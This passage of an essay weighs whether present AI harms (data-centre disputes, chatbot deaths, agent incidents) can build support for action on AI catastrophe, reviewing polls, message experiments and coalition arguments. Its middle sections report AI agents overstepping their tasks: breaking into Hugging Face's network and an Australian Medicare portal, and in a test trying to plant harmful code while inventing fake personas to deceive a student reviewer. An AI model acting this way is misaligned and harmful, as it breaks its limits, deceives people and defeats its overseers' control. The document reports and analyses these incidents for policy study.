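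Politicians are already moving towards this kind of bargain. At the White House in early 2026, large technology companies made an unenforceable promise to cover their own costs. Jon Husted, then a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced a bill that would make operators pay for the extra electricity and water costs. National Law Review advises developers to fund their own power supply and sign agreements that benefit the community. This could work, since two-thirds of the people who favour a local data centre in Gallup's poll cite its economic benefits.

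Money would not satisfy everyone. Opponents who live far from any site would not receive local payments, and someone who objects to the loss of open land may not want a discount on electricity. Mother Jones describes an older demand from Black environmental activists for a real say in whether such facilities get built in their communities, and payments would not meet that demand.

Cheaper power is the least that would satisfy many opponents of data centres, and it would not make any step towards an AI catastrophe harder. It might make a step easier, because a town that receives a yearly payment from a data centre has a reason to defend it.

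### Whom the neighbours can blame

The neighbours have hundreds of groups and support in both parties, and citizens started more than half of the November measures. They don't need money or spokespeople from catastrophe advocates, which makes them attractive coalition partners. They also include people no campaign would want. Tom's Hardware reports that someone fired 13 shots at an Indiana politician's home and left a "NO DATA CENTER" sign.

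Tracing their injury to a frontier developer is harder. One company may own the building, another may rent the computers, and many customers may use them. The utility sets the bill and a state regulator approves it.

Memphis, Tennessee, is the main exception. Elon Musk's xAI built its own site there to train Grok and powered it partly with gas turbines, and the county permitted 15 of them in July 2025. Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the pollution and the lack of public oversight. A resident can name the developer, point to the turbines and describe what she breathes, although proving they made her ill would take medical evidence. A campaign about this group should start with residents like her rather than with the national polls.

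The harm to data-centre neighbours has little in common with the causes of an AI catastrophe. The overnight hum comes from a data centre's normal operation and would be just as loud if the model inside were perfectly safe. Restricting data centres could still end up restricting models, but a 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a video-streaming centre and a frontier training site. A law aimed at catastrophe would have to cover what companies do inside the building.

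### What the agents did in 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits of their tests or tasks and acted against outsiders in at least three well-documented cases.

| Affected | What the agent was meant to do | Loss reported | Redress sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a company | Complete a test for OpenAI | Intrusion into its network and staff time, no published cost | Full records of the attack and $100 million of computing power |
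| Services Australia, a government agency | Research medical spending for OpenAI | Some non-public statistics and internal files | Investigation, possible prosecution, new law |
| A volunteer software project | Complete a test for a British government institute | Volunteers' time and trust, no successful sabotage | None reported |

OpenAI was testing two models with reduced safety restrictions, one of them unreleased, when agents got into Hugging Face's network. Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 actions. Commercial AI tools refused to help because they could not distinguish its investigation from an attack, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai.

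The Australian agent was researching an ordinary question about public spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, early on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It did so by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

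The third case began when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, ran one hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

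Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent used two accounts to reply that he was wrong. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

### A company, a portal and a student as victims

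Hugging Face is a credible victim but hard to pity. It is a well-known technology company with its own security staff, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has asked for cooperation more than sympathy. It is also unlikely to support advocates who want to restrict open models, because its business depends on sharing them and one helped it recover from the attack.

A statistics portal is an even less sympathetic victim. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists the breach alongside earlier Australian ones, including the 2022 theft of about 9.7 million people's data from the insurer Medibank. Data breaches are usually measured by how many people's private information got out, and by that measure the OpenAI case barely counts. Ministers were angry that a foreign company's software had broken into a government system and that the company had taken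 months to say so. Voters may share that anger even if they don't feel sorry for anyone.

Demir comes closest to the victim a campaign would want. Most people can imagine being in his position: he was trying to improve his CV after more than 20 internship rejections, and two apparent strangers told him he was wrong when he was right. But he lost some time and won the argument, which makes him more a hero than a victim. None of the three cases involves the bodily harm that Keck and Sikkink found in the most effective campaigns, so the story has to rely on what the agent did and what a more capable one might do. Researchers have since tested the Hugging Face case with focus groups.

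His case is also the hardest to blame on a developer. AISI designed the exercise, gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that would normally block hacking. Anthropic replied that the conditions were deliberately permissive and did not represent any model it sells (Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare, *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*). People who fear an AI catastrophe usually want more such government testing, so they would have to criticise how AISI ran the test while defending its right to run one.

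In the other two cases, the chain is shorter than for any other claimant group because OpenAI trained the models and set their tasks, with no customer involved.

### Whether this is what a loss of control looks like

In the Medicare breach, a system took harmful actions outside its task, and the people responsible did not notice in time to stop it. Many accounts of how a catastrophe might begin involve the same failure. People affected by unauthorised AI agents therefore pass the shared-cause test more clearly than any other claimants.

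Some security researchers think the Hugging Face attack happened because somebody at OpenAI set up the test environment badly. If they are right, the remedy is better engineering, and we can learn less about the models from the incident. But a catastrophe could also start with a badly isolated test, and an agent is unsafe if containment is all that stops it from causing trouble.

Sceptics have a better point about the agents' goals. In the hacking tests, people had asked the agents to hack, and the agents hacked the wrong systems. None of the reports describes an agent gathering power for a purpose of its own. The Medicare case is therefore the most useful of the three, even though it did very little damage, because nobody had asked that agent to break into anything. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". This is weaker than saying they broke an explicit rule, but it is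 still an admission that the company did not control what its agent did.

The number of cases may also grow. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible incidents of problematic behaviour by agents, though many may be trivial.

### Redress for an intrusion

Delangue demanded full records of what the agents did and computing power for security tools. The records would let outside researchers study how agents come to exceed their instructions, which would help prevent worse cases. The computing power would help defenders but would not change how OpenAI trains or tests its models. It would also be easier for OpenAI to provide, because the records might embarrass the company. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either demand when Jacobs wrote.

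In September 2026 a third party, the public interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. LASST wants a court order against unauthorised access to computers and business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

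LASST sued under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time spent countering an unlawful practice can count as such a loss, which is probably why LASST says it diverted work and resources to the incident. The law doesn't provide for damages, so the group can't win compensation that would end its complaint. California's rule against defendants blaming the AI, which Sam Nelson's parents also cite, took effect six months before the breach, so it clearly applies.

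The suit does poorly on independence because the injured company chose not to sue and an advocacy group did, which lets OpenAI present the case as politics. The order it seeks may also be weaker than it sounds. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers or causing such access, and the company could reply that it did not know what its agents were doing. LASST alleges wilful blindness to meet that defence. If a judge agreed, developers would have a strong reason to isolate their tests and watch them closely, which would reduce the risk of a worse escape.

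Demir is not reported to have asked for anything for himself. Mynet's *İnsan sandı, yapay zeka çıktı! Planını 24 yaşındaki Türk öğrenci bozdu* reports that he said developers need to understand the technology better instead of developing it further. That is close to what many advocates of action against AI catastrophe want, and he apparently reached this view through his own experience. But he is one person with no organisation behind him.

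Australia has the most power to get what it wants because it can pass laws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, and his government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law is adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Information Age says the breach has also given the government more reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. If that law requires developers to contain and monitor their agents, a small intrusion into a statistics website will have led to one of the clearest examples of carry-over so far. But Albanese's main complaint to Altman was that OpenAI had been slow to tell him. Requiring developers to report such breaches within a few days would address that complaint without making another breach less likely.

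## Experiments on whether concern carries over

A campaign built on present victims assumes that people who get angry about a chatbot death or a data centre will go on to support action against AI catastrophe. Advocates often cite opinion research to support this assumption, but hardly any studies test whether hearing about a present harm raises or lowers concern about catastrophe. Some studies instead compare messages to find out which one gets people to act, and others test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that are already happening.

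### Which messages get people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

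In its simplest form, the score for a message in this kind of test is

$$s = \frac{b - w}{n}$$

where *b* is the number of times people chose it as the most compelling, *w* the number of times they chose it as the least compelling, and *n* the number of times they saw it (here about 3,500). Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

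These results are easy to over-read because participants were forced to choose. Every set has one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero whatever people think of the messages. Even if all 18 messages would have led people to protest, one theme would still have ranked last. The ranking can help a campaign choose a message for a leaflet, but it can't show how many recruits a leaflet about extinction would lose. The study also didn't require participants to take any action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

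Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, so the low score for existential risk doesn't extend to every kind of AI catastrophe. They appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about world security may have raised those scores. Even so, a campaign that wants to talk about catastrophe directly might do better to warn of an engineered pandemic than of extinction.

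Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They name no funder in their paper. The result favors their argument that campaigns should start with everyday harms, although they are open about the limits of their test.

Social Change Lab, the group that urged campaigners in 2025 to link present harms with existential risk, ran a larger trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The group's own summary appears in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The researchers tested 11 arguments and found that AI's environmental effects were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction came last. Anger was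 more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety.

This trial had an advantage over the American one because participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. But the numbers people quote from it are second-hand, and come from an index on which environmental harms score 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores don't mean that an environmental message recruits seven times as many people as one about extinction. If the index simply sets the best argument's effect at 100, the gaps between scores depend on how large that effect was. If the best argument raised the share of people signing by 20 percentage points, a score of 14 would mean a rise of about three points. If it raised the share by only two points, the whole ranking would hardly matter.

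The groups may also have been too small to separate arguments in the middle of the ranking. If each person read only one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. With a quarter of them signing, the difference between any two arguments would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points.

Extinction came last in both studies, in two countries and with different methods, which makes this the best-supported result from either. Jobs came first in America and the environment came first in Britain, but the studies did not cover the same concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, and the British index has no separate entry for children. Child safety did come up more often in the British participants' own comments during the week when the Grok scandal was at its height, so the news can change a ranking like this quickly.

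Neither study supports choosing a message by how much it worries people. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) cites research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and concludes that warfare is therefore the issue most likely to prompt protest. In the trial, however, environmental harm was a stronger predictor of action. In experiments with nearly 15,000 people, chatbots changed attitudes and persuaded people to sign petitions and give money, but the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on actions.

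Social Change Lab's funding is a reason for some caution about its trial. On Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, the group sought $52,750 for research that included experiments of this kind. It listed the Climate Emergency Fund, the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust among its donors over the previous year, but did not link any of them to the trial. According to Waging Nonviolence, the Climate Emergency Fund has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A finding that environmental harm moves people most suits that strategy. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to shape the result afterwards, but someone with no stake in data centres should repeat the trial before other campaigns rely on it.

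### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The complaint that the 2023 pause letter ignored present harms has grown into a broader argument that fear of extinction distracts the public from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this argument with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

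The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes an experiment in which participants read different sets of news headlines. Some read about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present threats such as discrimination or misinformation, and others about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did.

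A result of "no distraction" is only as good as the study's ability to detect one. With about 3,600 people in each experiment, split evenly among four groups, each group would have had about 900. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{900}} \approx 0.09$$

standard deviations, where one standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally vary. A distraction effect much bigger than a tenth of a standard deviation should therefore have shown up, and combining the three experiments would have revealed a smaller one. That makes the result fairly strong evidence about what a few headlines do to one reader. Hoes and Gilardi work at a public university rather than for a campaign, which also makes them better placed than the other researchers to report an awkward answer.

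The result doesn't rule out diversion of time and money in legislatures and charities, which could happen even if no reader's concern ever fell.

The experiments also tested only one direction. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, but a campaign that recruits bereaved families needs to know how talk of present harms affects concern about catastrophe. The two effects may differ, though people sometimes cite the study as if they must be the same. A headline about extinction suggests that AI is powerful and that its makers can't control it, which might also make people trust ordinary AI products less. A story about a chatbot that flattered a lonely boy might instead make AI seem badly designed but not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

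Hoes and Gilardi may already have the data for an easy first test of whether concern carries over. One group in their experiment read about present threats, and that group's fear of catastrophe could be compared with the other participants'. The comparison would not show how people respond to the families' accounts, since a headline about misinformation is much milder than an account of a child's death.

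### Whether present harms make catastrophe more believable

The closest thing to a direct test comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like.

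Engagious expected that the script would first need to raise problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and that the credibility of those complaints would help it introduce catastrophic risk. In the first round, the script quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning about catastrophe, on the theory that people should believe the men who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

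For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering. Several brought up *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

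If this result holds, it is evidence against expecting sympathy for present victims to carry over by itself to concern about catastrophe. Conservatives in the first round already disliked what AI was doing to jobs and children, but the catastrophe argument still did not persuade them. They became more receptive after hearing about an incident that resembled the catastrophe. The shared-cause test would predict this. The result favours the least sympathetic claimants, a technology company and a government statistics portal, over the most sympathetic ones.

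But the evidence is thin. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups usually have fewer than a dozen people each. No control group heard the new script without the incident. Engagious also changed the script in other ways between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI is making people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and added an open admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious doesn't name its client, but it presents its main result as a compelling narrative for safety guardrails, which suggests that the client wanted one.

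Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, an emergency off switch and more say for citizens over data centres. A campaign might therefore get the policies it wants through a coalition without persuading anyone about extinction. But participants heard these proposals at the end of a script written to make the policies attractive. The opposing script relied on claims about miraculous gains in health and food production that few people believed. A real opponent would probably talk about China, which already worried the conservatives, although most of the men who raised it favoured a binding international agreement.

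Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 warnings about extinction and a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, then rose in August 2025, when Adam Raine's suicide was in the news. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly that month, which might mean that some concern carried over. But many people searching for regulation may have wanted rules about chatbots and teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search patterns are volatile, and they treat the small rise in extinction searches as a by-product of the suicide story.

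They still think that anger about present harms could lead to rules that reduce catastrophic risk, such as compulsory testing before release and independent audits. They say this will happen only if campaigners deliberately link each harm to the need for wider rules, and that the effort could stall at age restrictions for chatbots. Their message test supports the claim that present harms attract attention but doesn't test the link to wider rules.

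Making a distant danger feel close may not be enough to change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* on two subjects unrelated to AI risk. They asked Americans to write a story about how a distant event would affect their own lives, using suggestions from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about hackers attacking satellites. One comparison group read a story by an expert, and another used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

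| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Danger feels closer, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Danger feels closer, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for policy, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for policy, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.67 |

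Both dangers came to feel closer by nearly the same amount, but only the satellite story clearly changed what people thought the government should do. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect this is partly because science funding is more polarising. They also found larger effects among people who knew little about the subject, though not in every comparison. If AI is like science funding in this respect, a campaign could make the danger feel closer to voters without winning their support for any particular law.

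### When a victim's story shifts the blame

Putting one person at the centre of a campaign could also make people less likely to blame a company. In experiments described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed New York residents different television reports on the same issue. Some reports followed an individual (episodic framing), and others covered trends and policies (thematic framing). People who watched a report about one poor person were more likely to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while those who watched a report about trends were more likely to blame society or the government.

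A news report about Adam Raine could have the same effect if it dwells on his state of mind and on what his parents noticed. Viewers might conclude that the family should have stepped in, which is close to OpenAI's argument that the harm came from how Adam used the product. The effect varied by issue in Iyengar's experiments, however. People blamed society for unemployment whichever kind of report they saw, so displaced workers may be less likely to be blamed for losing their jobs. But those experiments took place in the 1980s, and some participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups thought it was their own responsibility to keep up with AI.

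*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a more recent experiment with short fictional stories about AI, which the researchers drafted with ChatGPT in 2023 and edited to match in length and tone. They concluded that vivid stories may be an effective way to highlight the risks, particularly if they show how the risks affect individual people. This is consistent with Iyengar's findings, because a story can make people more worried while leading them to blame the wrong person. Iyengar's poverty reports also had no one obvious to blame, whereas a lawsuit names a defendant. Ketelaars' protesters were most likely to repeat a charge when the organisers had blamed someone specific, so a campaign would probably do better to tell the story of the company's decisions as well as the death.

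Adding the wider danger to an individual's story may make people less willing to help. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about one hungry girl, but $1.43 when the appeal also gave figures for the millions of others in need. A campaign that moves from one teenager's death to a threat to all of humanity makes a similar shift. But when other researchers repeated the experiment with about a thousand people in 2023, they found no advantage for the single victim, so the 2007 result is a weak basis for planning a campaign.

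### Whether fear of losing control has halved

Advocates of present-harm messages sometimes say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while experts were increasingly warning about it. If so, the warnings may have backfired. They cite the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey, among others, when they write that concern has held steady at around 60%.

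Seismic carried out that survey only once, in June 2025, so it can't by itself show whether concern fell or held steady. Anyone who reports a trend must be comparing it with an earlier poll, which may have used different questions or covered different countries. Wording matters a great deal. When a British survey asked people to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, only about 9% mentioned AI. A question that describes the danger and asks whether people are concerned will get a far higher figure.

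Polls that repeat a question give better evidence. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, research co-author Jack Stilgoe says that people are becoming more concerned about AI, but he is referring to AI in general, not to loss of control.

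Concern therefore probably didn't halve, and "roughly flat" is a fair description up to mid-2025. That is disappointing for people who spent those years warning the public, but it doesn't show that their warnings backfired. Concern might have fallen without them, and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, catastrophe headlines increased people's fear of catastrophe. The YouGov polls also came before the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in. If Engagious is right about that incident, pollsters who repeat the old question should find a clear rise in concern.

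### An experiment that would test carry-over

A researcher could test directly whether concern carries over by having people read about a present harm and then asking what they think about AI catastrophe. Participants would read one of three true articles of the same length, about a death linked to a chatbot, a break-in by an AI agent, or a death caused by a faulty medicine. The medicine article would serve as a control, because any story about a careless company may make people want more regulation of everything. Half the readers of each article would then read a short argument about AI catastrophe, and the other half would read something unrelated.

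| First article | Followed by unrelated text | Followed by the catastrophe argument |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty medicine | Baseline | Effect of the argument alone |
| Chatbot death | Carry-over without any prompting | Whether the death makes the argument more convincing |
| Agent break-in | Carry-over without any prompting | Whether the break-in makes the argument more convincing |

The effect of a present harm is the difference between its readers and the medicine article's readers in the same column. A positive difference in concern about catastrophe would be carry-over, and a negative one would mean that the present harm had crowded catastrophe out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

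$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.1, that is 1,570 people in each group and about 9,400 in total. Social Change Lab's appeal on Manifund implies a recruitment cost of roughly $4 to $8 a person, so this experiment would cost between $40,000 and $80,000 before salaries. Many campaigns spend more than that on advertising.

The choice of questions could decide the result. If the researchers asked people to rank AI dangers, a present harm that moved above catastrophe would push catastrophe down, and the results would look like diversion even if nobody cared less about catastrophe. People should instead rate each danger separately. Sliders from 0 to 100, which Ashkinaze and colleagues used in their satellite study, leave more room for concern to rise among people who are already worried. The researchers should also ask about rules that would do nothing for the victim in the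 article, such as outside inspection of unreleased models, because support for parental controls after a story about a dead teenager would not count as carry-over. Asking who was to blame for the death would show whether Iyengar's effect applies to chatbots.

Participants should also have a chance to give away real money. The researchers could enter everyone in a draw for $100 and ask them to decide beforehand how to split it between themselves, a child-safety charity and a group that works on catastrophic risk. Letting people keep some is important because otherwise every dollar for one charity would have to come from the other. If the chatbot article raised gifts to the child-safety charity and lowered gifts to the catastrophe group, that would be diversion of money, and a campaign could use the amounts in its break-even calculation.

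A month later, the researchers could contact the same people and test for closure. A random half of those who had read about the chatbot death would learn that the company had settled with the family and that the state had passed a law on companion chatbots. If this half then supported inspecting frontier models less than the other half did, that would suggest the remedy had made people feel the problem was over. The experiment could isolate this effect, which historians of the disarmament movement can't do. Because some people would drop out between the two stages, the first would need more than the minimum number of participants.

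The researchers should report results for conservatives and liberals separately, given what Engagious found, and keep party labels out of the articles. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, so a politician's name in one article could spoil the comparison. The researchers should also publish their predictions in advance and take money from funders with no stake in the result, which rules out organisations that already fund data-centre groups, bereaved families or warnings about extinction.

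## What coalitions and laws have done with present victims

Child-safety groups, musicians and people who fear extinction from AI have lobbied the same legislators on several occasions, mostly in the United States. Experiments that test a message on individual readers can't show the effects of this combined lobbying. Advocates who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether these alliances help them, and people who campaign on present harms have their own reasons to avoid them.

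### The case for joining forces

Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks safety advocates can't counter the AI industry's money by persuasion alone and need allies who can supply votes and crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy argues that Congress will pass something on AI with or without safety advocates, and that the groups that have organised will decide what is in it. He calls lost jobs, surveillance, data centres and harm to children "symptoms", and sees the underlying problem as a set of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

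John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but also favours campaigning on more immediate concerns. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a developer is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. They could all want AI companies restrained without having heard of superintelligence.

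Others think present and future harms share a cause. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes both to power concentrating in a few companies, and argues that both would end if those companies stopped building AI. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes making the case for that common ground in unions, churches and town halls.

This description of the cause is too general to pass the shared-cause test. A union and a safety group could agree that OpenAI has too much power and still want opposite things done about it. Publishing model weights, for example, would spread power more widely but make misuse harder to prevent.

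### The case for keeping the groups apart

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that a mass movement would soon stop being useful against catastrophe. Useful demands change as the technology does. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on computing power for training, would already be out of date, and members who joined for one demand tend to see a new one as a betrayal. Members also can't tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leicht expects members to drift towards causes where progress is visible, such as jobs or the environment.

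Leicht also argues that a senator who wants the movement's votes will look for the easiest law that pleases it. If most members joined because of data centres, a law on data centres will satisfy them, and the senator will have no reason to regulate frontier models as well. This is the substitution problem, and he thinks the movement's size would make it worse.

Leicht also worries about reputation. Safety advocates have respected experts and a public that already favours regulation, and he fears a movement could discredit both. Opponents could dismiss real public anger as something donors had paid for, and blame researchers for whatever the most reckless protester says. Sherman's own career gives this worry some support. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction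 to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to account for its connection to him.

Leicht recommends working with claimants through narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency on its own issue, such as artists on copyright or workers on labour. His model is Encode, a youth group that has had some success with laws against child abuse images. McCoy also wants allies with their own members, so the two disagree mainly about whether safety advocates should build one movement with a shared account of AI or make separate bargains with groups that don't share that account.

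Some safety advocates doubt that even these bargains are worth much. They think the policies that would prevent a catastrophe are drastic, such as an international halt to frontier development. A legislator will vote for that only if she believes companies are trying to build something more capable than any human and don't know how to control it. Someone who came to the subject through a death linked to a chatbot may think the problem is faulty chatbots. A coalition on present harms could then win a modest law without its members getting any closer to understanding why they might need a drastic one.

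In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, predicts that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm the safety advocates in such an alliance, and mentions the argument over data centres' water use. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* suggests a way to avoid this. The organisers let people come for any reason but set the demand, a conditional pause, in advance. That can work for a march, where the organisers choose the slogan, but it is much harder in a legislature, where someone else writes the final text.

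### Critics who distrust the word "safety"

People who work on present harms have the opposite fear, that they will contribute the victims' cases and someone else will choose the remedy. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, the policy director at the research institute Data & Society, responded to the speech in which Kamala Harris asked whether a threat from a deepfake was existential for its target. Many of his colleagues welcomed her attention to present harms, but Chen objected that she had put those harms under the heading of safety.

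Chen's argument comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this promise made lawful violence look legitimate, and reformers modernised the police instead of reducing what the police did. Chen expects "safe AI" to have a similar effect. Campaigners who object that AI companies take people's data and weaken workers would get audits and reporting requirements, and the companies would otherwise carry on as before.

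I think he is right about some claimants. Many catastrophe advocates ask for audits, incident reports and published safety plans, which may be suitable remedies for a dangerous model but would do nothing for a labeler in Nairobi who earns a few dollars a day. If her association endorsed a campaign for audits, it would be helping with someone else's problem and should expect something in return.

The better-known complaint is that talk of catastrophe takes limited money, talent and attention from people whom AI has already harmed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. On this view, focusing on unlikely but enormous dangers postpones justice for people who are suffering now, many of them already marginalised. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on ordinary readers' concern about present harms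 in their experiments, but they didn't study donors or researchers.

Roytburg and Miller's own data show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Across 6,442 papers, about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Cooperation therefore looks fragile, but the data don't show that one field has grown at the other's expense.

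*Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, comes closer to testing that. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, and none named Black communities. 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

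Some of that last gap comes from the definitions, because the model classed research on harms to people and groups as ethics. The same paper's counts suggest that ethics research kept growing. The three conferences devoted to it accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, and their share of the sample rose from 2.0% to 2.3%. One of the three began in 2021, but leaving it out hardly changes the result. Safety research may have taken the prestige, or most of the new researchers, without ethics research shrinking.

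Early grants support the same conclusion. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the best-known warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The warnings didn't leave either group without money, though ChatGPT had made every AI cause more fashionable by then, and both might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

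### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

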